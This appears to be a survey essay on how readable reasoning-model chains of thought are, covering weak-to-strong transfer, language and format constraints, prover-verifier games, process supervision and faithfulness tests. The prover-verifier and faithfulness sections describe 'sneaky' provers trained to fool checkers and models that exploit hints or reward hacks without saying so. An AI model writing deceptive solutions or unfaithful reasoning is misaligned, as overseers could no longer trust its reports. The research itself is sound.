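Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how much one model's written reasoning helps a weaker one. They collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open reasoning models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. For problems the strong models had solved, they gave the first few sentences of the reasoning to one of two small models, Phi-3-Mini or Llama-3.2-1B, and let it continue to an answer. They repeated this, adding three sentences each time, until the small model had the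 whole chain. A chain's "transfer utility" is the small model's average accuracy over all these starting points. If the small model fails with less than half the chain and succeeds from there on, the score is about 50%.

The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh out of twelve on this measure. Some other results:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for short reasoning | Rank for transfer utility |
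|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and its transfer utility, which is how useful its reasoning is to weaker models. The correlation is −0.37 after allowing for length. They conclude that the highest-performing models write the least useful reasoning. The table supports this only loosely, since Kimi K2 Thinking and R1 are among the four most accurate models and the three with the highest transfer utility. The correlation between the twelve models' overall ranks is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models. The models also differ in size, design and training, so even a strong correlation wouldn't show that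 GPT-OSS-120B would lose accuracy if it explained itself more fully.

The relation with length is stronger. Longer reasoning was more useful to the weaker models, with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B wrote 686 tokens on average and OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716. The ranking stayed broadly the same when the researchers removed every starting point that already contained the correct answer. Those starting points might explain part of the advantage, because a long chain can reach the answer early and spend the rest of its length checking it, which lets the small model copy the answer. Length does not fully explain the ranking. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B both write concisely and rank low for transfer utility, but Magistral Small ranks last while writing about as briefly as Gemma 3 27B.

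These results suggest that making reasoning teachable mainly adds tokens rather than reducing accuracy. They also suggest that brevity is a poor measure of readability. A person may prefer a short explanation, but a weaker reader often needs the steps it leaves out.

Transfer utility also predicted how well a weak model could catch mistakes, at least in mathematics. The researchers had small models judge whether chains of thought were correct, including some with errors inserted by a larger model. The more useful a model's reasoning was to weaker models, the more often a flagged chain really was wrong. The correlation was 0.90 when Phi-3-Mini judged chains with inserted errors. When the errors were the strong models' own, Phi-3-Mini judged the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B better than that of the larger, more accurate model in the same family. It scored 0.63 on the smaller model's reasoning and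 0.47 on the larger model's, using a measure that combines catching errors with avoiding false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On the science questions, the relation disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because checking them takes knowledge that small models lack.

The readers in this study were all language models, and people might rank the twelve models' reasoning differently. Roytburg and colleagues also leave open whether accuracy must conflict with usefulness to weaker readers, since developers have mostly not tried to improve both. The researchers tested three reward models, which are programs that score a model's output so that training can improve it. On problems that all twelve models had solved, the scores had almost no relation to how much the reasoning helped a weaker model.

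## Does making a model reason in plain language lower its accuracy?

One way to price readable reasoning is to take a model that drifts away from plain language, stop the drift and count the answers it loses. DeepSeek-AI ran a test of this kind while building R1. Because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, R1's training included an extra reward, which *DeepSeek-R1* defines as a simple fraction:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

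A 1,000-word chain of thought that includes 100 Chinese words would get a language reward of 0.9 if the target were English. DeepSeek-AI added this reward directly to the rest of the score. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a correct answer with that chain gets 1.9 in total, and a wrong answer reached entirely in English gets 1. The model therefore never gains by giving up a correct answer to reason only in English. The language reward matters most when all 16 attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, because little else then separates them. Training divides by the spread of the scores, so even a small difference in language has a full effect on those questions.

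DeepSeek-AI observed the "slight degradation" it reported in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that had learned from R1's outputs and has 7 billion parameters to R1's 671 billion. The company trained this smaller model once with the language reward and once without it. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning, while with the reward its language stayed consistent. Accuracy with the reward was about the same on a mathematics benchmark and slightly lower on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek-AI shows the two runs in a chart but gives no figures for the difference.

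Among the finished large models, however, the more readable one scored higher. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 77.9% for R1-Zero. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of readability, because R1 also learned from hundreds of thousands of selected examples, from which DeepSeek-AI had removed chains of thought in mixed languages. But it does show that a developer can make a model's reasoning more readable while keeping the model at least as accurate.

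### Taking English away from a Chinese answer

Some researchers think models mix languages because it helps them. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of Alibaba's QwQ. When they gave it the MATH-500 problems in Chinese, it switched language in 77.4% of its answers, about seven times per problem on average. Many of the switches look practical. For example, the English word "undefined" takes one token, while the Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous, since one of them can also mean "meaningless". The model also used English for the names of theorems and methods. It sometimes changed language completely when stuck, but it usually still failed to solve those problems.

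To test whether mixing English and Chinese helped, Li and colleagues blocked every English word as the model wrote, forcing it to choose the most likely Chinese token instead. Accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017).

This is good evidence that QwQ-32B-Preview needs to use English, but weak evidence that mixing languages beats plain language. When the problems were in English, the model used Chinese in only 0.6% of its answers and scored about as well as it did when mixing freely on the Chinese versions. A rule against Chinese would have affected about three of the 500 answers to the English problems, assuming the model always picked its most likely token. The ban on English was also a harsh test, because it took effect while the model was solving a problem and the model had no training in how to work around it.

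On fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, however, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. Li and colleagues think it reasons better in Chinese on those questions but still switches to English out of habit. They then trained a small classifier to predict whether a given switch would help or harm. Using it to decide when the model should switch raised accuracy by up to 2.92 points, so probably only some of the model's own switching is useful.

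Outcome-based training seems to produce most of the mixing. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without that training, switched language on 8.8% of the Chinese problems. Li and colleagues also found that a small model mixed languages more and more during its training, and that its mixed answers to a question scored better than its answers in one language. The final version of QwQ switched on only 29.2% of the problems, which they suspect is because Alibaba added a rule about language. Contrary to DeepSeek-AI's account, they measured less switching on the Chinese problems in R1-Zero than in R1 (10.9% against 27.1%), possibly because they always took the model's most likely token.

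### Languages the model learned less well

People who don't read English or Chinese can lose more accuracy by having a model reason in a language they understand. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six open reasoning models on mathematics and science questions in 11 languages, including Spanish, Thai, Swahili and Telugu. Asking a model to think in a particular language often had no effect. R1-Distill-32B almost always thought in English when asked to think in French, and mostly in Chinese when asked to think in Japanese.

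The researchers then wrote the first line of the reasoning themselves, in the chosen language. The line stated that the model would start thinking in that language as requested, and the model continued from there. On AIME problems, this raised R1-Distill-32B's use of the chosen language from 46% to 98% of the time, but its accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0%. The accuracy of Skywork-OR1-32B, a model from another developer, fell from 44.8% to 29.6%.

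These losses are much larger than any DeepSeek-AI reported, probably mainly because the models had learned to reason mostly from English and Chinese text, and less because of the constraint on expression. Qi and colleagues found that the models were consistently more accurate when they reasoned in English, even if the question was in another language. Making such a model reason in Telugu keeps it from using most of what it learned about solving problems, as well as limiting how it can word the solution. A user in Hyderabad who wants to check the reasoning in Telugu would therefore get less accurate answers, at least with models like these, while a developer in California who wants readable English reasoning would avoid this loss.

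If the problem is a lack of training in the language, more training should reduce the loss. Qi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 or 250 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then used the right language more often but still lost accuracy. But that is very little training compared with what the model had received in English.

Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, went much further with Japanese. He started from Qwen-3-Swallow-8B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B that other researchers had trained further on a large amount of Japanese text. He first trained it on translated reasoning, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct formatting, reasoning in Japanese and correct answers. In a stricter stage after that, the model had to get both the answer and its formatting right. The finished model included Japanese in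 every chain of thought on every test, even when the question was in English.

The extra Japanese text was essential. When Jinnai put the original Qwen-3-8B through the same early steps, only 6 of 192 reasoning chains contained any Japanese after 15,000 rounds of reinforcement learning. The Swallow version had needed a few hundred rounds. The original model almost never produced Japanese reasoning that training could reward, much as the small model in the previous section never produced a useful private code.

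The Japanese-reasoning model was competitive with English-reasoning versions on questions in English, but it did worse on Japanese versions of the mathematics and science tests. One would expect the opposite if reasoning in Japanese itself lowered accuracy. Jinnai suspects the cause was the training mix, in which most of the practice problems were in English even though the reasoning was in Japanese. The model also lost accuracy on tests of moral judgement and cultural bias, scoring 85.8% on one where Swallow scored 97.9%. It did worse on moral questions written by English speakers as well as on Japanese ones, so it had probably lost some general judgement during weeks of training on mathematics and code.

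Jinnai's results have other weaknesses. The study capped each answer at 4,096 tokens, which is short for hard mathematics (the mathematical examples DeepSeek-AI used to train R1 averaged about 6,100), and some of the training data may have overlapped with the tests. Training also led the model to open 84.8% of its reasoning chains with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. A Japanese reader can understand this question, but it adds nothing to the solution.

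### Explanations that people find easy

Plain English can still be tiring to read, and R1's reasoning often is. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether reasoning that people find easier to follow is also better material for training other models. They fine-tuned four small models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on questions about which events in a passage overlapped in time. Each model learned from one of four kinds of reasoning:

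- R1's own chains of thought
- summaries of those chains in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards
- short, correct derivations that a program built from the relevant facts

R1's raw reasoning gave the highest accuracy in all four models except Qwen3-8B, and the program's derivations gave some of the lowest. Human readers had nearly the opposite preference. Twenty-five people rated each kind on a five-point scale for how well they could follow it, how predictable it was and whether it left gaps. R1's reasoning averaged 3.4, while the program's derivations scored between 4.6 and 4.9. Readers also found R1's reasoning far more mentally demanding.

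Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use the chain of thought only to improve performance and produce explanations for people separately. Their experiment doesn't quite support that, because the four kinds of reasoning differ in much more than readability. A summary of under 100 words leaves out most of the intermediate steps, and the program's derivations mainly point to the relevant facts. A small model that learns from them gets less training in working through a problem and writes fewer tokens when it solves one itself. Roytburg and colleagues similarly found that weaker models given reasoning benefited more from longer chains. A fairer test would be to rewrite R1's reasoning to make each step clearer without removing any, then compare the results at equal length.

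Separate explanations also don't help anyone looking for signs of cheating, who needs the text that the model actually used.

### The cost of a strict format

Experiments with output formats avoid the problem of unfamiliar languages because the model still reasons in English. It must arrange its text in a format such as JSON, which uses labelled fields and brackets that software can read easily. If constraints on expression lower accuracy in general, a strict format should too. JSON is not plain prose, so these experiments are better evidence about the effect of writing under rules than about the effect of writing readably.

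Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that some models did much worse on grade-school math problems when they had to put their reasoning and answer in named JSON fields than when they answered freely. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 23.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 76.0% to 49.3%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's barely changed. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% when asked for JSON without named fields, so the JSON format alone did not lower its accuracy.

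Two faults account for part of these results. Software could not read about 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers on this test, and asking Claude to repair broken output raised scores. In another task, which involved joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in its JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field every time, so it answered without a chain of thought. A developer can avoid that error by making the model write its reasoning first.

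Another objection is that the prompts being compared are unequal. Instructions for a strict format are usually longer and require more, so they could lower a model's accuracy even if the format itself did not. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested this with three prompts on the hardest level of a set of competition problems. The first told the model to think step by step. The second required JSON with fields for understanding the problem, the known values, the approach and a check of each step. The third required the same content in ordinary prose.

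| Model | Step by step | Same content in prose | Same content in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The objection is partly right. For both weaker models, the longer instructions alone lowered accuracy by about 8 points, and writing in JSON lowered it by another 19 to 28. Most of Haiku's loss came from running out of tokens before it finished, which a higher limit would fix. But GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even when Fan gave it four times as many tokens and it finished every answer.

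Haiku's result also depends on the fields Fan chose. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, asked the same model for JSON with only a reasoning field and an answer field, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about a point. Their broader tests covered ten models, four formats and three problem sets in mathematics, science and logic. Simply asking for a format lowered the average accuracy of each of the six open models, by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Three of the four closed models improved slightly.

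Lee and colleagues also found that about 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free ones, typically by more than 100 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often when the format made the text much shorter or much longer. A model that fills in a form tends to write less reasoning, so it loses the computation that the missing text would have provided. In the extreme case, one of Fan's tests, software forced GPT-4o-mini to reply only by filling in the inputs to a function. The model wrote no reasoning beforehand, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

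Letting the model reason freely before it formats the answer removes most of the loss. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B lost 6 or 7 points on each of the three sets of problems without a separate chain of thought, but lost or gained only about a point with one. Answering freely and then reformatting in a second step also worked, though it used roughly twice as many tokens. Neither method helped as reliably with writing tasks, where asking for LaTeX, a typesetting language, made the prose itself worse.

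This is encouraging for anyone who only wants the final answer in a particular form, but less useful for those who want to read the reasoning, because the method works by leaving the chain of thought unrestricted. If a developer requires plain language in the chain itself, the developer can no longer read any difficult reasoning that the model does elsewhere.

### When the loss is large

The measured losses range from zero to more than half of a model's accuracy. In this table, "instructed" includes cases where researchers wrote the first line of the reasoning.

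| Constraint | Model | Task | Change in accuracy | Retrained or only instructed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for one language | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Mathematics | About none | Retrained | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Reward for one language | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Coding | Slightly lower | Retrained | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Chinese only | QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH-500 in Chinese | −5.6 points | Neither; software blocked English | Li and colleagues |
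| Chinese only | QwQ-32B-Preview | Chinese entrance exam | Higher | Neither; software blocked English | Li and colleagues |
| Chosen language, average of 11 | R1-Distill-32B | AIME | −8.5 points | Instructed | Qi and colleagues |
| Chosen language, average of 11 | R1-Distill-32B | Grade-school mathematics | +1.5 points | Instructed | Qi and colleagues |
| Chosen language, average of 11 | Skywork-OR1-32B | AIME | −15.2 points | Instructed | Qi and colleagues |
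| Japanese only | Qwen-3-Swallow-8B | Mathematics, science and code in English | Roughly none | Retrained | Jinnai |
| Summaries in place of R1's reasoning | Three of four small models | Questions about time | Lower | Retrained | Bhambri and colleagues |
| JSON with two fields | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Grade-school mathematics | −26.7 points | Instructed | Tam and colleagues |
| JSON with many fields | GPT-4o-mini | Hard competition problems | −28.0 points | Instructed | Fan |
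| JSON with many fields | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hard competition problems | −0.6 points | Instructed | Fan |
| Four formats, average | Qwen3-32B | Mathematics, science and logic | −5.8 points | Instructed | Lee and colleagues |
| Four formats, average | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mathematics, science and logic | +1.2 points | Instructed | Lee and colleagues |

The difficulty of the problem has the clearest effect on how much accuracy a model loses. R1-Distill-32B lost a third of its correct answers on AIME when it had to use the chosen language, but none on grade-school problems. Fan found that JSON had no significant effect on grade-school mathematics for any model, including GPT-4o-mini, which did badly on harder problems. He argues that writing under a rule uses some of the model's capacity, which matters only when the problem needs all of it. A simpler possibility is that easy problems need few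 steps, so a model can write awkwardly or briefly and still finish. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, is an exception because it lost a great deal of accuracy on easy problems.

The effect of model size is less certain. Qi and colleagues say that larger models lose less accuracy when they have to think in the chosen language. On AIME, the R1-Distill models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 9.1, 12.8 and 8.5 points. Those losses show no trend in points, but they fall with size as shares of each model's original accuracy, from 52% to 47% to 33%. The Skywork models showed the opposite pattern on graduate-level science, where the 7-billion-parameter model lost 12% of its correct answers and the 32-billion-parameter model lost 26%. Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that something other than size matters. GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points on average when asked for a particular format,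 but its successor, GPT-5.4-nano, gained 2.5. OpenAI doesn't say what changed, though training on structured output is a plausible reason.

Training probably matters more than model size. Accuracy fell most when researchers imposed a rule on a finished model, while DeepSeek-AI and Jinnai trained their models under such a rule and saw little or no loss on most tests. The comparison is loose because the rules, languages and tasks also differed. Nobody in these studies measured a model's loss from a rule before and after training it thoroughly under that rule. Qi and colleagues came closest, but training on a few hundred examples did not remove the loss.

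None of the language experiments used a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). R1 was close to that level in early 2025, but DeepSeek-AI ran its comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model. No developer appears to have published accuracy figures from 2026 for a frontier model with and without a rule about the language it reasons in.

The closest available test is Fan's, in which Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on AIME problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it had to use JSON. Wrong answers more than doubled, from 5 to 12 out of 133, though whether chance could explain the difference depends on how many answers changed in each direction. Fan takes this as evidence that strong models also lose accuracy under a strict format once the problems are hard enough. The result is weak evidence about plain English, since these models have had far more training in it than in JSON. To measure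 the effect of reasoning in plain English, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without a reward for readable reasoning, and test both versions on problems near the limit of what they can solve.

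## What does it cost to make answers easy to check?

A developer can require only that a model's solutions be easy to check, without making rules about how the model reasons. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues measured how much capability models lose under this requirement, using grade-school word problems and models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family.

Researchers first trained a model for correct answers alone. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible, even when the answer was right. People then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model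 couldn't solve reliably, where checking is most useful.

### A game between a writer and a checker

Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other to keep solutions easy to check. The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. The prover's original training had used about a thousand times as much computation as the verifier's.

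The prover is either "helpful" or "sneaky", depending on its instructions. Both roles earn reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the helpful prover's solutions must be correct and the sneaky prover's must be incorrect. The training problems were the usual grade-school set plus 100,000 similar ones generated with ChatGPT, split evenly between the prover and the verifier.

Each round starts with the verifier learning to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains in both roles against the new verifier. Both models are reset at the start of each round, so only the verifier's examples carry over. A trick that worked in one round becomes training material for the next verifier, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

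The sneaky prover's tricks had become subtler by round 3. For example, it correctly added the areas of three rooms to get 1,150 square feet, but then divided by 400 square feet per gallon of paint and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. It rounded up to four gallons instead of three, and every later step followed correctly from the error.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for a batch of attempts at the same problem. Suppose the verifier gives four attempts the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, for an average of 0.5:

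| Attempt | Score minus average | Answer | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | Correct | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 0.5 | Wrong | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | Correct | −1 | −1 |
| D | −1.5 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover is penalised more for a correct solution that the verifier scores low than for a wrong one that it scores fairly high. Kirchner and colleagues chose this deliberately. They also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of finding errors.

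The researchers also analyzed an ideal version of the game, in which the verifier commits to a way of scoring and the prover then plays both the helpful and sneaky roles as well as it can. They proved that when neither the verifier nor the prover can gain by changing strategy, the helpful prover solves every problem convincingly and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. If a wrong solution still earned a positive score, the sneaky prover would use it, and the verifier would lose points that a perfect verifier would keep. The proof assumes that the prover can write any solution, and nothing guarantees that training real networks will reach this state.

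### Half of the gain

Kim and Lee report that the model trained to give checkable answers solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. By these figures, the legibility tax in this experiment was 20 points, and the checkable model got twice as many problems wrong. According to OpenAI, the game achieved half of the improvement that came from training for correctness alone, which implies that the model started at about 40%.

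In return, people could follow the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues collected about 16,000 judgements from 75 people, and excluded four people who did no better than chance. By the end of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the original model's, though by then the helpful prover was correctly solving much harder problems.

However, in a pilot study, ten judges became less accurate at assessing the sneaky prover's solutions from round to round, even as later verifiers became harder to fool. The judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. If the result holds, the game helps people check a model trained to give correct answers, but it also produces a model that is better at deceiving them.

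The 20 points may overstate how much accuracy is lost by making answers easy to check. The helpful and sneaky provers were one network with different instructions, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round. The reward also put convincing the verifier ahead of being correct. The comparison would have been fairer if the researchers had stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to read. But they tested only easy problems with fairly standard solutions, and the loss could be larger on hard ones.

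The tax also depends on the verifier's size. Results were similar when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense, in one case giving a child's age in dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but people found the solutions hard to judge. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that poor training settings caused the problems in these two extreme cases. But a strong verifier probably puts little pressure on the prover to write for weaker readers.

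### A second model to do the explaining

In this game, the prover has to work out the answer in the same text it uses to convince the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues thought this might limit its accuracy, so they suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a clear justification. In the experiments with JSON, reasoning freely before formatting the answer had a similar benefit.

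Kim and Lee tried this with small open models. They trained a solver, Llama-2-7b-chat, only to give correct answers. A translator, built from the same model, then rewrote the solver's solution for a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. The translator had two roles: a faithful one, in which it had to keep the solver's answer, and a sneaky one, in which it had to argue for a wrong answer and was shown the right answer so that it could avoid it.

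| | Kirchner and colleagues | Kim and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 40% (implied) | 9.6% |
| Trained only for correctness | 80% | 57.0% |
| Trained with the ordinary game | 60% | 22.3% |
| Solver plus translator | Not tested | 56.9% |
| Tax from the ordinary game | 20 points, half of the gain | 34.7 points, 73% of the gain |
| Tax with a translator | Not tested | 0.1 points, 0.2% of the gain |

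With the translator, the loss of accuracy almost disappears. The difference of 0.1 points is about one problem in a test of 1,024. The remaining burden is mostly extra computation, because the system writes two solutions to every problem and the developer must train another model.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because a translator that copies the solver's answer will always be about as accurate as the solver. Making the solution easier to check is harder, and Kim and Lee have little evidence that they did. They noticed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they had no human judges. Their verifier also had about a fifth as many parameters as the translator, a much smaller gap than in the OpenAI experiment, so a solution that passed the verifier might still be hard for a person to follow.

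Kim and Lee's comparison probably also exaggerates how much separating the two jobs helps. The prover in their ordinary game could not reason before writing its proof, and they acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of its low accuracy. A fairer test would let that prover write a private chain of thought first.

With a separate translator, the explanation also no longer comes from the process that found the answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver, which is a much weaker standard than Jacovi and Goldberg's. If the solver guessed the answer or copied it from a leaked answer key, the translator could still write a clean derivation. A reader checking a sum loses nothing, because they can check the derivation on its own. But if a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode and the translator cites the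 applicant's income instead, the applicant doesn't learn the real reason, even if the explanation is easy to follow and every fact in it is true.

The translator also has to argue for wrong answers, because it must keep the solver's answer and the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. In these cases, the faithful translator in Kim and Lee's proof does the same thing as the sneaky one, and only a good verifier protects the reader. The reward they used in practice reduces this danger by penalising the most convincing arguments for wrong answers.

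### Checkable steps that raise accuracy

Solutions with checkable steps can also help a system find more right answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of training a verifier on solutions to math problems: outcome supervision, where the verifier learns from whether the final answer is right, and process supervision, where it learns from whether each step is right.

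Outcome supervision and process supervision can disagree about the same solution. Someone simplifying 16/64 might cross out both sixes and get 1/4. Outcome supervision treats this solution as a good example because the answer is correct, but process supervision marks the crossing-out as an error.

Process supervision worked better at every amount of training data the researchers tried. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of such methods, puts the improvement at about 8%. To find the source of the improvement, Lightman and colleagues replaced human labellers with a large verifier. Training on its judgments of whole solutions worked better than training on final-answer checks, which accept lucky solutions like the one above, and training on its judgments of individual steps worked better still. Training a verifier on where solutions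 go wrong therefore seems to help beyond filtering out lucky answers.

This is consistent with the legibility tax, because the comparison holds the solutions fixed and changes only what the verifier learns from them. It also suggests that a developer could recover some of the lost accuracy by generating many checkable solutions and keeping the one that the verifier scores highest. The verifiers in the OpenAI experiment got better over the rounds at picking a correct solution from an equal mix of correct and incorrect ones. Kirchner and colleagues didn't measure how many of the 20 points this method would recover in ordinary use, and it would require extra tokens on every problem.

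The main drawback of process supervision is that every reasoning step needs a label. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a legal compliance assistant that reasons in 12 steps, all of which would need labels, whereas outcome supervision needs only the final verdict. *AutoPSV* (2024) tried to produce step labels automatically. It trained a verifier on final answers, used the verifier to estimate the chance of success after each step, and marked a step as the first error if the estimate dropped far enough.

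Reasoning models such as R1-Zero then made large gains from rewards for final answers alone, which need no step labels. Theory also supports this approach. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the training data cover the possible solutions well enough, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps. That factor could still be large for a long chain of thought. The paper attributes any practical advantage of process supervision to weaknesses in the algorithms that learn from outcomes.

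The move to outcome rewards also removed a reason for models to write clearly. Labelers have to identify and understand a step before they can label it, but outcome rewards don't depend on the steps.

Developers can still check steps after training. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a system that answers financial questions and has a checker to verify the intermediate arithmetic and the sources of its citations. The checker doesn't need the right answer, so it can work on new questions.

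### Proofs that only a computer can follow

In mathematics, a solution can be easy to check but almost impossible for people to read. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. If the proof passes, a mathematician who doesn't understand the argument can still be confident that the conclusion follows from the premises.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, but OpenAI acknowledged that some proofs without a Lean version might contain errors.

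Experts have struggled to read at least some of the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Several of the papers have since been retracted or amended.

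Lean can confirm only what someone has written in Lean, and a person still has to make sure it matches the claim in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean proof and the paper's argument in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who worked through the paper would then be studying a different argument from the one the computer had checked.

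The manuscripts suggest that a model can do research-level mathematics without writing readable proofs, and that Lean can make many of those proofs checkable anyway. Mathematicians must then do much of the work of understanding them. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that an independent advisory group wants AI companies to fund that work, and OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that a person had already edited the manuscript for one of the most prominent results, about the Riemann zeta function, to make it easier to read.

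## Is the written reasoning true, and does making it truer cost accuracy?

A reader can trust a Lean proof without knowing how the model found it. But someone who reads a chain of thought to learn why a model rejected a loan application, or whether it cheated, also needs the text to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Nobody can yet read a large network's internal calculations well enough to compare them with its written reasoning, so researchers change the question or the reasoning and check whether the text and the answer change as they would if the reasoning were faithful.

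Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question, then switches to A when the researchers ask again and add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". The professor's opinion probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Miles Turpin and colleagues drew attention to unfaithful reasoning in 2023, when they found that models justified answers biased against certain demographic groups without mentioning the bias.

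Another test, which Tamera Lanham and colleagues developed the same year, is to cut the reasoning short or put a mistake in it. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on the text. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran the mistake version on a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. They inserted a mistake into one step and let the model write the remaining steps. Its final answer changed for only 9.6% of questions. This suggests the written steps often did little to determine the answer, although a model that notices a mistake and corrects it will also keep its answer.

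### How often models mention a hint

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran hint tests on reasoning models. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that the models failed to acknowledge the hints' influence in their chains of thought. Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models learned to exploit the hints but rarely mentioned them.

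Newer results look better for the chain of thought and worse for the answer that follows it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer. In 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither, and in 0.5% only in the answer. Overall, the chain of thought mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases and the answer in about a third, so hiding or abandoning the chain of thought would lose most of these mentions.

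These percentages depend heavily on what counts as mentioning a hint. *Lie to Me* reports that its models were faithful in 69.7% of cases when Claude Sonnet graded them, but in 82.6% when an automatic pipeline based partly on text patterns did. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Grading is difficult partly because a model can write "the user thinks it's A" and then give an apparently independent argument for A, without ever acknowledging that the user's opinion affected its answer. A keyword search would count this as a mention, but the stricter rule that Turpin and colleagues gave their judge would not.

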